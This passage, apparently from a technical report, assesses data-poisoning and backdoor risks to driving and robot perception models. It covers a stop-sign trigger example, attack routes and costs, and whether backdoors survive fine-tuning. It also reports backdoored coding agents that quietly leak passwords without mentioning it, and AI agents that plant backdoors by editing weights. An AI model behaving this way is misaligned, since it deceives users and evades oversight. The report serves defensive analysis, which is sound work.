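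The usual reply is that the outside model has to drive well, which includes handling unusual situations smoothly, while the safety channel only has to prevent collisions and can be cruder and more cautious. NVIDIA describes this division in the Mercedes-Benz CLA, where an AI system does the core driving and a classical safety system runs in parallel to add redundancy and guardrails. A carmaker that buys both systems from the same company should still ask whether any network in the safety system shares data or weights with the AI system.

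This reply is convincing when a simple channel can recognise danger without understanding the scene, as when a radar detects a stationary lorry ahead. It is much less convincing for stop signs, because a radar detects no danger at an empty junction until another car appears. Without a map, the car can find a sign only with a camera and image recognition, which in practice probably means another neural network. The carmaker can keep the outside model, but it may have to restrict the car to mapped roads, make it slow down at every junction, or keep a human driver responsible.

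## Fourth view: deliberate poisoning is a minor risk in industry

Supporters of the fourth view think a carmaker should spend money on filming more stop signs in heavy rain rather than on signed records, model scans and a second sensor channel. They accept that someone could plant a backdoor in the stop-sign detector, but they expect hardly anyone to try, because outsiders cannot reach the data and a saboteur has easier ways to cause a crash.

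Few people have defended this position at length for cars or machines. The best-known argument comes from research on systems such as phishing filters. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) point to abundant evidence that real attackers use simple tactics against machine learning. They say this is why security staff have not prioritised defences against academic attacks, many of which rely on calculations called gradients.

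The other argument for this view is that ordinary mistakes can outnumber deliberate ones. Suppose 10,000 of the training images show a stop sign and honest annotators miss 2% of the signs. The dataset then has 200 missing boxes without any sabotage, four times as many as the 50 in the yellow-square attack. Gaps in the data, such as too few images of heavy rain, also matter because every car in the fleet will drive in heavy rain, whereas the yellow square may never appear on any road.

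The count of missing boxes is not very persuasive, because the 200 accidental omissions are scattered over all kinds of signs and outweighed by thousands of correct boxes, whereas the 50 deliberate ones all push the network towards ignoring signs with yellow squares. But labelling every stop sign twice would catch most omissions of either kind, so the first and fourth views both recommend it.

### What practitioners report

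Kumar, Nyström and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives*, interviewed developers and security staff at 28 organisations. One security analyst named targeted phishing and malware as the main threats and said that attacks on machine learning looked "futuristic". Only six organisations were ready to assign staff to the problem. When asked which attack would hurt them most, interviewees gave poisoning the most votes, with ten. Backdoored models got four, and attacks on the machine-learning supply chain got none. These answers are compatible because the question was about damage, not likelihood. They also provide little evidence about vehicles, since none of the organisations seems to have made physical products such as cars or drones.

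Two larger surveys followed. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2022) questioned 139 practitioners for *Machine Learning Security in Industry*, and 24 of them had seen someone get round an AI system at work. Only five described an attack on machine learning itself. Three of these were attempts to fool a finished model. Two of the three involved autonomous vehicles, and the respondents doubted that anyone had caused them on purpose.

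The other two were poisoning, though one was described only vaguely. In the second, labelling staff at a partner company felt threatened by automation and would "either stall or sabotage the labeling effort". This is close to the running example, except that the staff apparently wanted to spoil the model, not hide anything in it.

Many respondents considered poisoning irrelevant to their work. The most common reason was that outsiders had no access to the data (14 replies), followed by the nature of the application (9) and doubt that anyone would want to attack (8). One respondent's company got its training data from clinical studies it ran itself.

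*Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2023) tests the point about access with a survey of 271 practitioners, about 9% of whom worked for carmakers or their suppliers. Of these 271, 71.6% said outsiders had no access to their training data. Only 4.7% let outsiders reach both the training data and the inputs of the running model. The standard backdoor attack requires both. Academic papers had assumed much more access. Of 32 papers on backdoors, 20 assumed the attacker could change 10% to 30% of the training data.

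These numbers are the best evidence for the fourth view, but they apply poorly to cars. Anyone can alter a car's inputs with a sticker, so an attacker needs only access to the training data, and 6.6% of respondents said their training data were public. The question was about access by people outside the company, so it probably missed hired labelling firms, which handle the data legitimately. The yellow-square attack changes about 0.1% of the images, far less than assumed in the papers. In addition, 48.1% of respondents fine-tuned third-party models, which an attacker can poison without touching the customer's data.

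Newer surveys are much smaller. *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (Kakkad, Chung and colleagues, 2026) had only 12 respondents, some recruited at a conference in 2023. Respondents with a security background worried more about attacks on machine learning, while a background in machine learning made no clear difference. Engineers who build models may therefore be unworried because they have not encountered the problem, although security specialists may also tend to overestimate the threat.

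Lambros and Wilson (2026), in *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)*, describe how about 29 practitioners rated the security risks of software built on language models. In the final top ten, data and model poisoning ranked in a group of three just below the two leading risks. This is higher than one would expect under the fourth view, but the rating applies to chatbots and similar software, which often learn from public text.

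### The record of incidents

Many of the best-known poisoning cases are demonstrations. In 2023 the French company Mithril Security altered an open language model to give a false answer about the first person on the Moon. It uploaded the model, called PoisonGPT, to the Hugging Face hub under a name one letter away from the real developer's. According to TechNews' *AI 投毒成本低到嚇人* (2026), the security lecturer Katie Paxton-Fear poisoned an open model in about an hour for less than $100.

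*You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviews cases that others had presented as real attacks, mostly from a public catalogue kept by the US research organisation MITRE. Academics had carried out some of them without malice, and others would not have served a real attacker's goals. A demonstration proves that an attack can work, but the people who stage one want to publish it, a motive that a saboteur lacks.

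Malicious code in model files is a recurring problem. In early 2024 the security firm JFrog reported finding about a hundred malicious models on Hugging Face. File formats that store only numbers stop this kind of malware, but poisoned datasets and model checkpoints can still cause coding agents to run an attacker's code, as Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Trained to betray*.

Some people poison data openly, as a protest or a prank. In 2016 Twitter users fed abusive messages to Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from its conversations, and within a day it was posting abuse itself. Nightshade, a tool that researchers at the University of Chicago released in 2024, lets artists change their pictures almost invisibly so that image generators trained on them learn the wrong associations. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* describes activists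 with similar aims and warns of collateral damage. A carmaker that scrapes pictures from the web could suffer some of that damage, but it would more likely end up with a slightly worse detector than with one containing a trigger that an attacker could use.

The ByteDance intern is the clearest case of an insider sabotaging a company's own models. The remaining category, a confirmed backdoor in a deployed vehicle or industrial model, matters most for safety.

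Fernández Llorca, Hamon and colleagues (2024), in *Testing autonomous vehicles and AI*, found no reports of poisoning incidents involving autonomous vehicles in the media or in earlier research. They graded attacks on four levels, from a weakness in a type of AI that cars use (I) to a reported vulnerability in a car on the road (IV). All but one of the poisoning and backdoor attacks they list are at level II, meaning that researchers attacked a driving task in the laboratory. The exception, at level III, made a small test vehicle misread lane markings. The review is not fully independent of the surveys, because Kathrin Grosse, who led both surveys, is one of its authors.

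It is hard to establish whether this category is still empty in December 2026. *The hidden cost of data poisoning in machine learning* (Anand, 2026) describes a rise in poisoning attacks, but its evidence for the danger includes a laboratory study in which 250 documents were enough to plant a backdoor in a language model. Lambros and Wilson collected 7,714 public incident records but could not estimate how many poisoning cases their method missed, and they had to rank poisoning on the practitioners' votes alone.

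### Cheaper ways to cause a crash

Apruzzese and colleagues studied which methods attackers choose. In July 2022, a security company's deep-learning phishing detector was unsure about some 9,000 web pages. Most of these pages simply looked unlike anything in the training data. In a small sample of the rest, the researchers found decades-old tricks. They also studied a 2021 contest to evade such a detector, in which the first- and third-place teams relied only on their own expertise.

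These findings are about fooling a finished model, and Apruzzese and colleagues concede that they cannot yet prove that real attackers avoid gradients. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) still cites them for the lack of evidence in network intrusion. But their economic point, that an attacker will choose the cheapest method that achieves the goal, also applies to poisoning. Somebody who wants to harm people with a car or a machine has roughly the following options.

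| | Poison the dataset | Breach a controller | Cover the sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access needed | An account at the labelling firm or a supplier | A route into the plant's or vehicle's network | A ladder |
| Time | Months or years before the cars are on sale | Weeks to years | Minutes |
| Testing in advance | Only on a finished car | On a controller of the same type | Not needed |
| Who is affected | Cars with this detector, at signs with the trigger | One plant or vehicle, sometimes many | Every driver at one junction |
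| Traces | Perhaps some log entries | Malware and network records | A covered sign |
| Likely motive | Harming one maker, or keeping an attack in reserve | Sabotage or extortion | Mischief or local harm |

Attackers have targeted industrial control systems directly. In 2017, malware known as Triton reached the safety controllers of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia and was discovered after the controllers shut the plant down. There is no comparable public case of a poisoned industrial model.

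The sign is also a better target than the detector for an attacker who only wants to cause a crash. Suppose 1,000 cars a day pass a junction and 2% of them use the backdoored detector. The yellow square can affect 20 cars a day, whereas a bag over the sign can affect all 1,000. Covering the sign already works and requires no inside help.

But for a different kind of attacker, covering signs is no substitute for the backdoor. Drivers and road crews see a normal stop sign with a bit of yellow on it, so the marked sign may stay up for months. The backdoor also harms only one manufacturer's cars. An extortionist or an unscrupulous competitor might not need a crash, because a video of the car repeatedly ignoring a stop sign could be enough to force a recall.

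### A backdoor that nobody reports

The lack of known incidents is not strong evidence that the risk is minor, because poisoning is hard to notice. A backdoor's effects look like an ordinary perception failure, and Fernández Llorca and colleagues note that observers generally assume real-world failures of vision systems have innocent causes. Some of the data that crash investigators need are proprietary and hard to obtain. Even an investigator with a picture of the sign would need to suspect that the sticker caused the failure.

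Reporting is also weak. Bieringer, McGregor and colleagues (2024) found in *Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready* that AI security incident reporting lacked practical standards. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, lists attacks on model integrity among the incidents that still have no clear method of detection or attribution.

The lack of reported incidents is good evidence that poisoning is not common, but poor evidence that it never happens. Suppose ten vehicle models contained a backdoor, and each had a 5% chance of being found and made public by now. The chance that none had been reported would be 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. With 100 such models it would be 0.6%. The 5% is a guess, but similar figures lead to the same conclusion. A company deciding how much to spend across all its projects can reasonably rely on poisoning being uncommon. A safety engineer who has to argue that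 one particular detector is free of backdoors needs something closer to evidence that poisoning never happens. Fernández Llorca and colleagues found no incidents but still recommend checking every production model for backdoors.

### Whole fleets and patient attackers

Another objection to the fourth view is scale. A bag covers one sign, but a carmaker installs the same weights in every car of a model line, perhaps a million of them. This objection is only partly right for the stop-sign detector, because the attacker still has to put a sticker at every junction they target. It would be much stronger if other people spread the trigger, for example if thousands of them put up a promotional sticker without knowing what it did.

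States may also be willing to put in effort that would deter a criminal. In 2024 an engineer at Microsoft discovered a backdoor in XZ Utils, a compression tool that many Linux systems include. Someone using the name Jia Tan had contributed to the project for more than two years before inserting it. That person has not been publicly identified, though many security researchers suspect a state. The engineer noticed because logins were taking about half a second too long. A backdoor in a detector's weights would cause no such delay, since the network does the same amount of arithmetic with or without it.

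An attacker planning years ahead would still have reasons to prefer other targets. Industrial controllers can stay in service for decades, while a carmaker may replace its detector before the attacker wants to use the backdoor, and the attacker may not know it has been replaced. But poisoned images last longer than poisoned weights. If the 50 pictures stay in the dataset, each new detector trained on it may learn to ignore the same signs.

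## How easily an attacker can reach training data

In the larger survey by Grosse and colleagues, most practitioners said that outsiders could not reach their training data, and the fourth view relies heavily on that answer. How far a carmaker can rely on that answer depends on where its data come from. Developers scrape some data from the web, pay crowds or contractors to label other data, and record the rest themselves. In each case an attacker has to get enough poisoned examples into the dataset to change the model.

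### Data scraped from the web

Large image datasets such as LAION-400M are lists of links with captions, so each developer downloads the images separately. Some of the linked websites close over time, and anyone can then register the abandoned domains and put different images there. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) found ten popular datasets vulnerable to this attack. For $60, they could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M, about 40,000 images, or the same share of a similar dataset, COYO-700M.

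Older datasets were more exposed because more of their links had died. With $1,000, an attacker could have bought control of at least 0.05% of LAION-400M, but at least 0.6% of FaceScrub, a collection of celebrity faces from 2014. COYO-700M was exposed on the day of its release because collecting it took nearly a year and some sites had already closed.

Carlini and colleagues bought six abandoned web domains per dataset, returned an error message to every visitor, and counted more than 800 downloads in six months that they could have poisoned. They tested poisoning only on their own computers, where they replaced 1,000 of LAION-400M's pictures (0.00025%) and trained an image model on the result. The model then misclassified a picture of their choice in 60% of cases. The attack targeted that one picture and did not create a backdoor with a trigger, but it worked without control over the captions.

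Carlini and colleagues' other attack targeted Wikipedia. Developers train on copies of the encyclopedia that its operator makes on a published schedule, and an edit made just before an article is copied stays in that copy even if volunteers undo it minutes later. From past edits, the researchers estimated that an attacker could get malicious edits into 6.5% of English articles. For other languages, the estimates ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%. They concede that Wikipedia would probably block anyone who tried this on such a scale.

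Carlini and colleagues warned the maintainers before publishing. Six datasets, including LAION-400M, now come with hashes of the original images, and the most popular download program can check them. But the check also rejects images that have changed for harmless reasons, such as a website resizing its pictures, which probably explains most mismatches. Of 3.3 million images in one dataset from 2018, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched the original, so a developer who insists on matching hashes would lose two-thirds of the dataset. Three large datasets that appeared after the first version of the paper had no hashes. For Wikipedia, the proposed fixes were to copy articles in random order or hold each copy back for review. Wikimedia acknowledged the weakness, but Carlini and colleagues report no change to the copies.

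They also looked for signs that someone had already used the first attack. In one dataset they found a single suspicious address, whose new owner was showing advertisements, and in LAION-400M they found none. This way into scraped data is cheap and well documented, but nobody has yet caught a real attacker using it.

### How much poison is enough

Researchers used to assume that the success of a poisoning attack depends on the share of the training data that is poisoned. This would make large models safer, because 0.1% of a huge text collection is more than most attackers could write or place. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested the assumption by training 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Larger models were trained on more text, as is usual, and each training set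 contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents meant to teach the model to produce gibberish whenever it met a trigger phrase.

The study measured gibberish by perplexity, a score for how unpredictable each word of the output is. A rise of 50 indicates visible damage. With 250 poisoned documents the rise exceeded 200 at every model size, and with 100 the attack failed. The 250 documents contain about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. If the attack's success had depended on the poisoned share of the training text, the attacker would have needed about 5,400 documents to poison the largest model as effectively as the smallest.

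They repeated the test with other backdoors, including one that taught an existing model with 6.9 billion parameters to switch from English to German at the trigger. The poisoned share varied from 0.1% to 5%, and success still depended on how many poisoned examples the model had seen. Further training on clean text alone slowly weakened the backdoor, at a speed that depended on how they had mixed in the poison. In another test, they fine-tuned a model to obey harmful requests that contained a trigger. Raising the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to the attack.

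A gibberish backdoor is an easy target. Anthropic, an AI company whose researchers took part in the study, says they chose it partly because they could measure it without further training. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) objects that the result does not prove that 250 documents could plant a complex behaviour, such as stealing data, in the largest models.

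Later experiments support both this objection and the main finding. Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026), in *SilentCall*, fine-tuned a small model 161 times, trying to make it secretly upload the user's passwords from a certain date. No run produced a backdoor with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, whatever their share of the data. Success became common at about 1,000, and near the boundary between failure and success, the run's random starting conditions determined the outcome. The number of poisoned examples mattered again, but this backdoor needed several times as many as the gibberish one.

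Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tried to make a model run an attacker's command when a rare string appeared. With 2,500 poisoned documents among 100 billion tokens, the command appeared for only 1.4% of triggered prompts, even though the model had 32 attempts at each. With 200 times as many poisoned documents, it appeared for 20%. Each figure comes from a single training run, and they measured both after much further training on clean data, which may have weakened the backdoor.

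Clean data can even help the attacker. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, trained a small network to read handwritten digits. They added 500 pictures of the digits 0 to 4 with a white patch in the corner and the wrong label, 7. When they tested the network on other digits with the patch, it classified 9.8% of them as 7. When they also added 9,000 ordinary, correctly labelled pictures of 0 to 4, this rose to 60.5%. Their explanation is that the label 7 could at first be linked to either the patch or the digits, but once the training data also included those digits without the patch, only the patch could explain the 7.

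A carmaker that merges deliveries from several suppliers might train a trial model on one delivery alone, find no backdoor, and accept the data, although the same pictures would create one once the deliveries were merged. In the yellow-square attack, thousands of ordinary stop signs with correct boxes provide this sort of contrast.

### Image and driving models

Researchers who work on image models still mostly report shares, and the shares are higher than for text.

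| Source | Model | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *CIS-BA* (2025) | Object detector | Success rises with the share of poisoned images and levels off above 0.9% |
| *Test-Time Attention Purification for Backdoored Large Vision Language Models* (2026) | Model that answers questions about pictures | No backdoor at 0.1%, with three kinds of trigger |
| *BackdoorVLM* (2025) | Similar model | Some image triggers weak at 1%, all reliable at about 5% |

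Measuring the share of poisoned examples in one dataset doesn't reveal whether an attack's success depended on that share or on the number of poisoned examples. Keeping either one low may not prevent an attack, since *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* (2025) shows that a single poisoned example can be enough to backdoor some simple models.

Going by these figures, the 50 poisoned images in the running example may be too few. They make up about 0.1% of the 52,000 training images, and 0.5% of the 10,000 or so that show a stop sign. If the attacker needed to poison 0.9% of the whole set, as in the object-detector experiment, that would be about 470 images. A random check of 1,000 labels would then include nine of them on average, and the chance of including none would be about one in 8,000. Honest annotators who miss 2% of stop signs would leave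 about four missing boxes in the same sample. A reviewer who found 13 missing boxes, nine of them on signs with a yellow square, would probably become suspicious. An attacker who needs more poisoned images is easier to catch, so the number required matters as much to the defender as how the attacker reaches the data.

Developers can also screen images automatically. *Securing Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) reports a program that distinguished poisoned from clean pictures of German traffic signs with over 99% accuracy. But half of the test pictures were poisoned, a far larger share than in the stop-sign dataset. At the lowest accuracy reported, 99.11%, the program would misclassify around 460 images in that dataset, far more than the 50 poisoned images it would need to find. The program was also trained on the same kind of tampering it was tested on.

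### Crowds and contractors

Companies hire labelling firms and also send images to freelancers through websites. *One-to-Multiple Clean-Label Image Camouflage (OmClic) based Backdoor Attack on Deep Learning* (2023) gives the example of FLIC, a common vision dataset annotated on Amazon Mechanical Turk, where almost anybody can sign up to do small tasks.

An outside annotator can plant a backdoor by falsifying labels alone, though many buyers have considered outside labelling safe as long as they control the images. In *Clean-image Backdoor Attacks* (2024), the annotator picks a feature that some images already have, such as a certain colour or object, and gives all of those images the same wrong label. The network then learns the feature as a trigger. In *Label Poisoning is All You Need* (2023), the attacker picks a trigger, such as four patches in the corners of an image, and works out which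 labels to falsify in a set of clean images so that the trained model will respond to it. This weakens the defence of separating uploading from labelling, because an annotator may not need an image containing the trigger. Both attacks concern classifiers, and a detector that draws boxes may be harder to manipulate this way.

There is much less evidence on whether an attacker could get a job at a labelling firm. Souly and colleagues say adversaries might infiltrate the contractors who supply fine-tuning data, but note that researchers have studied this less than poisoning the public web. Nobody has published a cost for getting into a labelling firm comparable to Carlini's $60 estimate for poisoning web data. The closest to a real case comes from Grosse and colleagues' earlier survey, in which staff at a partner company who feared for their jobs talked of sabotage.

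An attacker can probably get work as an annotator without much difficulty, since labelling firms hire large numbers of people for routine work and a car buyer rarely knows who they are. The amount of work a single annotator sees limits what they can do. In the earlier example, the attacker handled 400 stop-sign frames, so they could not carry out an attack that needs about 470 omissions, even by leaving out every box. Several annotators would have to cooperate, or the attacker would need wider rights, such as those of a reviewer or the person who writes the labelling instructions. Platforms that let one person open many accounts remove this limit.

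### Shared datasets, fleets and maps

Carmakers and universities share driving recordings so that others need not collect their own. In *Assessing the Operational Impact of Poisoning Attacks over Augmented 3D Point Cloud*, Lazrag and Gonzalez-Manzano (2026) poisoned public datasets of this kind, made of the three-dimensional points that a laser scanner records. Data augmentation, the practice of generating varied copies of the training data, did not remove the poison. It carried over into the generated data, and classifiers trained on that data made wrong decisions. The developers in the BSI example used generative AI to add rain and glare to their images. If any of the originals had been bad, this might have produced more bad images.

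Cars on the road also send recordings back to their makers, who use them to train the next version. *Bait and Switch* (2020) describes an attacker who makes small physical changes to places where cars collect data, without ever touching a computer. The network learns a false connection between the change and whatever happens there. The labels are all correct, so auditing them reveals nothing wrong. The red advertising board described earlier is an attack of this type.

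An attacker may find it easier to add many images to fleet data than to the other kinds. A single approach to a sign at 50 km/h produces about 170 frames, so three approaches to the same board would yield more than 470. However, developers discard most neighbouring frames because they are nearly identical, and a fleet's recordings come from thousands of places. The attacker also cannot control which recordings the carmaker keeps. To affect a large fleet's data, an attacker would need boards in many towns, and a passer-by might notice them.

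Some researchers have designed triggers that look normal. *BadDreamer* (2026) poisons a model that predicts the next few moments of a driving video, so that an oncoming delivery rider in yellow vanishes from the predicted scene and the road appears clear. *Towards Stealthy and Effective Backdoor Attacks on Lane Detection* (2025), written partly by staff of a laboratory at the Chinese carmaker Changan, uses an image generator to produce triggers that blend into the road scene. *ShrinkBox* (2025) uses a patch on a car as the trigger to attack a driver-assistance system that judges the distance to other cars from the height of the boxes around them. All three assume that the attacker can change the training data, so they add evidence about possible harm but not about how easily an attacker could get that access.

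Open maps have the same weakness as Wikipedia, because anyone can edit them and companies work from copies. In 2018 an antisemitic name for New York appeared on maps in Snapchat and other apps. A vandal had put it into OpenStreetMap, the volunteer-run map, and the supplier Mapbox passed it on after volunteers had already removed it. A false map entry could disable the check that supporters of the third view want to run beside the stop-sign detector, though it would not poison the detector itself. A carmaker that uses a map to catch missed stop signs should therefore find out who can delete signs from it.

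### Data recorded in-house

A carmaker that uses its own staff to record road footage keeps most outsiders away from the data. An attacker could still go through the staff, the accounts or the route the data take. *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) lists intercepting data between the vehicle and storage as one method of poisoning. Encrypting the recordings and hashing them in the car would remove much of this risk.

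Engineers also use coding agents, language models that write and run programs, and these give attackers a newer route into the company. The poisoned datasets and checkpoints that Minnich and colleagues warned about in November 2026 reach such agents during post-training, the stages that follow pretraining. In the *SilentCall* experiment, the triggered agent made the malicious call in at least 99.6% of cases, nearly always next to the call the user had asked for, and its replies didn't mention it. If a carmaker's data team relied on such an agent, the attacker could collect the passwords to the image store without meeting an employee.

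Hu and colleagues found that ordinary text can serve as a trigger. One of their triggers was any file path containing a particular company's name, which the victim's own request supplies. With 0.1% of the training text poisoned, 92.7% of such prompts led to the malicious command at least once in 32 attempts. As a defence, Pallakonda and colleagues built a monitor that checks each call before it runs, instead of relying on what the agent reports. It caught every malicious call and wrongly flagged 1.73% of legitimate ones, but all the malicious calls carried the same command.

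### Skipping the data

An attacker who can publish a model doesn't need anyone else's dataset, as Katie Paxton-Fear's $100 experiment of July 2026 demonstrated. Paxton-Fear, who according to TechNews also works for the security company Semgrep, described the experiment in a thread on X, and Antipov (2026) gives the details in *Доверяете коду от искусственного интеллекта?*. She first found that fine-tuning could change a model's coding style. She then used ten training examples to make it write code with a flaw that lets outsiders run commands. The flaw kept appearing with new prompts and in unfamiliar subjects, and larger models were easier to compromise than small ones.

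Comparing Paxton-Fear's ten examples with the 250 and 750 of the other experiments is misleading, because she controlled the whole training run and nothing diluted her examples. Antipov reports that the model regularly produced flawed code, which suggests a general tendency rather than a backdoor activated by a rare trigger. Ordinary tests have a fair chance of finding such a tendency. The experiment doesn't show how hard it is to get examples into someone else's dataset, but it does show that the cost of altering a model is no obstacle and that the attacker's real task is to persuade somebody to use the altered model.

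Backdoors have since become cheaper to plant, and attackers can now do it without training a model. *AI Agents Plant Hidden Backdoors in Vision Models by Editing Weights Directly* (Faisal, 2026) reports on work at Purdue and Stony Brook universities in which AI agents planted backdoors in five open models that process images and text. The agents used no training data, changed as little as 0.0003% of the weights, and spent under $30 per backdoor. Even perfect records of the training data would not reveal this tampering, because it happens after training.

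### Which routes lead to the stop-sign detector

| Type of data | Who could poison it | Strength of the evidence on access | Way into the detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scraped from the web | Anyone with a small budget | Strong, measured on real datasets | Through a backbone trained on web images, or directly if the developer adds scraped pictures |
| Labelled by a crowd or contractor | An annotator, reviewer or thief with their password | Weak, and mostly laboratory work on what bad labels can do | Direct |
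| Shared driving datasets | A contributor or the host | Weak | Direct if the developer mixes them in, otherwise through the backbone |
| Fleet and in-house recordings | Someone who alters the roadside, an insider, or an intruder | Weak for the roadside, stronger for stolen accounts | Direct |
| None (weights altered) | The model's publisher, or someone who breaks into the hub | Strong for open models | Through the backbone |

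Poisoning images on the web is the best-documented route, but also the least direct. The BSI example uses camera images from German roads and weights from a truck's perception system. Poisoned web images could affect the detector only if the truck model's makers had started from a general model trained on scraped images, as is common in computer vision, and if the backdoor survived two further rounds of training. An attacker targeting one carmaker would find this hard to plan because they could not know who would use the poisoned images.

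The labelling firm is a much more plausible place to attack, because the detector is trained directly on its labels and the survey answers about outsiders probably do not cover its staff. A carmaker can estimate its exposure by asking the firm how many employees could change several hundred stop-sign bounding boxes without a second person's approval.

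## Whether a backdoor survives fine-tuning and compression

In the BSI example, engineers build the stop-sign detector by fine-tuning the weights of a truck's perception system on about 52,000 images, then shrink the result to fit the car's computer. If these steps always removed backdoors, a carmaker could buy the truck model without worrying much about its history. But fine-tuning can only remove backdoors that were already in the purchased weights. The 50 images with yellow squares are part of the fine-tuning data, so no clean training comes after them.

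### From American to Swedish traffic signs

Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) ran the first traffic-sign experiment in *BadNets*. They digitally added a yellow square, a bomb or a flower, each about the size of a Post-it note, to training pictures of US signs and changed the labels. The resulting detectors classified more than 90% of stop signs with these digital triggers as speed-limit signs. The researchers also photographed a stop sign near their office with a real yellow Post-it attached, and the detector classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

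They also trained a detector to give signs carrying the trigger a random wrong label, and tested what happens when a customer adapts it to Swedish signs. The customer retrains the last three layers from scratch on clean Swedish pictures and leaves the earlier layers, which extract shapes and colours, unchanged.

| Network | Clean signs read correctly | Triggered signs read correctly |
|---|---|---|
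| US, honest | 90.0% | 82.0% |
| US, backdoored | 86.4% | 1.3% |
| Swedish, from the honest US network | 72.7% | 70.2% |
| Swedish, from the backdoored US network | 74.9% | 61.6% |
| Same, with the backdoor amplified 20 times | 68.3% | 45.1% |

Retraining greatly weakened the backdoor but didn't remove it. The trigger lowered the Swedish network's accuracy by 13 percentage points, compared with 2.5 points for its counterpart without the backdoor. The customer would have had no warning, since the backdoored network was slightly more accurate on clean signs. Gu and colleagues found groups of neurons in the unchanged layers that respond only to the trigger, and these still responded in the Swedish network. An attacker can strengthen the backdoor by amplifying these neurons before publishing the model, though this somewhat reduces accuracy on clean signs.

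### A backdoor in a general image encoder

Developers now often start from an encoder, a general model that turns a picture into a list of numbers, called features, that describe it. *BadEncoder* (2021) presents a way to plant a backdoor in the encoder so that it passes to whatever a customer builds on top. The attacker picks a reference picture from the internet, such as a priority-road sign, and trains the encoder further to minimise

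L = L₀ + λ₁L₁ + λ₂L₂

L₀ is small when any picture with the trigger gets nearly the same features as the reference picture. L₁ is small when the reference picture keeps the features a clean encoder would give it, and L₂ is small when ordinary pictures keep theirs. λ₁ and λ₂ balance the three parts. A customer then trains a classifier on these features with clean, correctly labelled pictures. The classifier learns to label features like those of the reference picture "priority road", so the customer completes the backdoor without seeing the trigger.

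In one test, the attack put a backdoor in an encoder that Google had trained on ImageNet, a large photo collection. A classifier built on it read 98.9% of German traffic signs with the trigger as priority-road signs. Its accuracy on clean signs was 78.4%, compared with 76.5% for a classifier built on the original encoder. The attack also succeeded 99.3% of the time on CLIP, an OpenAI model trained on 400 million pictures with text. A single encoder could carry backdoors for traffic signs, house numbers and everyday objects at once.

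The attacker has to guess the customer's task and the class, and the classifier must recognise the reference picture. Three truck photographs, used separately as the reference, gave success rates of 99.7%, 11.6% and 0.2%, but together they gave 99.2%. The trigger was a white square in the corner of a digital image. The customer trained only the new classifier and left the encoder unchanged, so the result applies most directly to integrators who freeze the encoder, for example because they have few images of their own.

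### Robots and driving models

A backdoor is harder to preserve when fine-tuning also changes the backbone. The best recent evidence comes from vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. In *Inject Once Survive Later*, Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2026) planted a backdoor in three such models, then fine-tuned them on clean demonstrations, as a customer would. The trigger was an everyday object, such as a blue mug. After fine-tuning, the attack success rates in simulation were still 95.3%, 91.7% and 85.9%. An earlier attack, *BadVLA* (2025), kept a success rate of only 31.7% on the first model, and a plain image patch kept 7.8%.

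Zhou and colleagues tested a backdoor on a real robot arm, with a real mug as the trigger, and report a score of 79.8%. The score measures how much of the robot's normal performance the trigger destroys. That performance was poor, since the arm completed only about 28% of its tasks without the mug. With the mug, it completed about 5%. The result is still the most relevant one for a carmaker, because the trigger was a physical object and the model had been fine-tuned on clean data before the test.

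*Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) went further and made the robot carry out a different task chosen by the attacker. In simulation, this worked in 86.4% of trials before clean fine-tuning, 77.4% after 1,000 steps and 73.4% after 5,000. Success on ordinary tasks also fell, from 95.2% to 90.2%, so some of this decline was a general loss of performance.

They also tested the backdoor on a real robot arm, but did not fine-tune the model on clean data afterwards. When a blue cup was on the table, the arm ignored its instruction and put the cup on a plate in 46 of 80 trials. It failed at its instructed task in 72 of 80 trials with the cup present and in 32 of 80 without it. The attacker poisoned only two of about 200 demonstrations per task, but also controlled the training procedure, which a dishonest annotator would not.

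Other attacks on robots also use real objects. *AttackVLA* (2025) combines a blue cube with a phrase in the instruction, and *FlowHijack* (2026) can use the state of an ordinary object as the trigger. All these robots work at a table, where the trigger is close to the camera. A 10-centimetre sticker seen from 80 metres by a full-HD camera with a 60-degree field of view is only about two pixels wide. An attacker would therefore need a larger yellow square. Otherwise, the detector might detect the stop sign from far away and miss it only as the car gets closer.

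For models that drive cars, figures from before and after fine-tuning are hard to find. *Multimodal Backdoor Attack on VLMs for Autonomous Driving* (2026) uses graffiti and text in different languages as triggers, and *Natural Reflection Backdoor Attack on Vision Language Model for Autonomous Driving* (2025) uses reflections. The graffiti attack even improved the model's answers on clean inputs.

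Language models can keep a backdoor after being fine-tuned for a completely different task. *MetaBackdoor* (2026) describes a model that reveals its confidential instructions when the input reaches a certain length. After fine-tuning to sort news articles, it still did so about 40% of the time, and it sorted the news about as well as a clean model (91.6% against 91.7%).

### Why clean training leaves the trigger alone

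Training corrects a network's mistakes, and a backdoored network makes no unusual mistakes on clean data. For a single weight, one step of ordinary training makes the change

Δw = −η·δ·a

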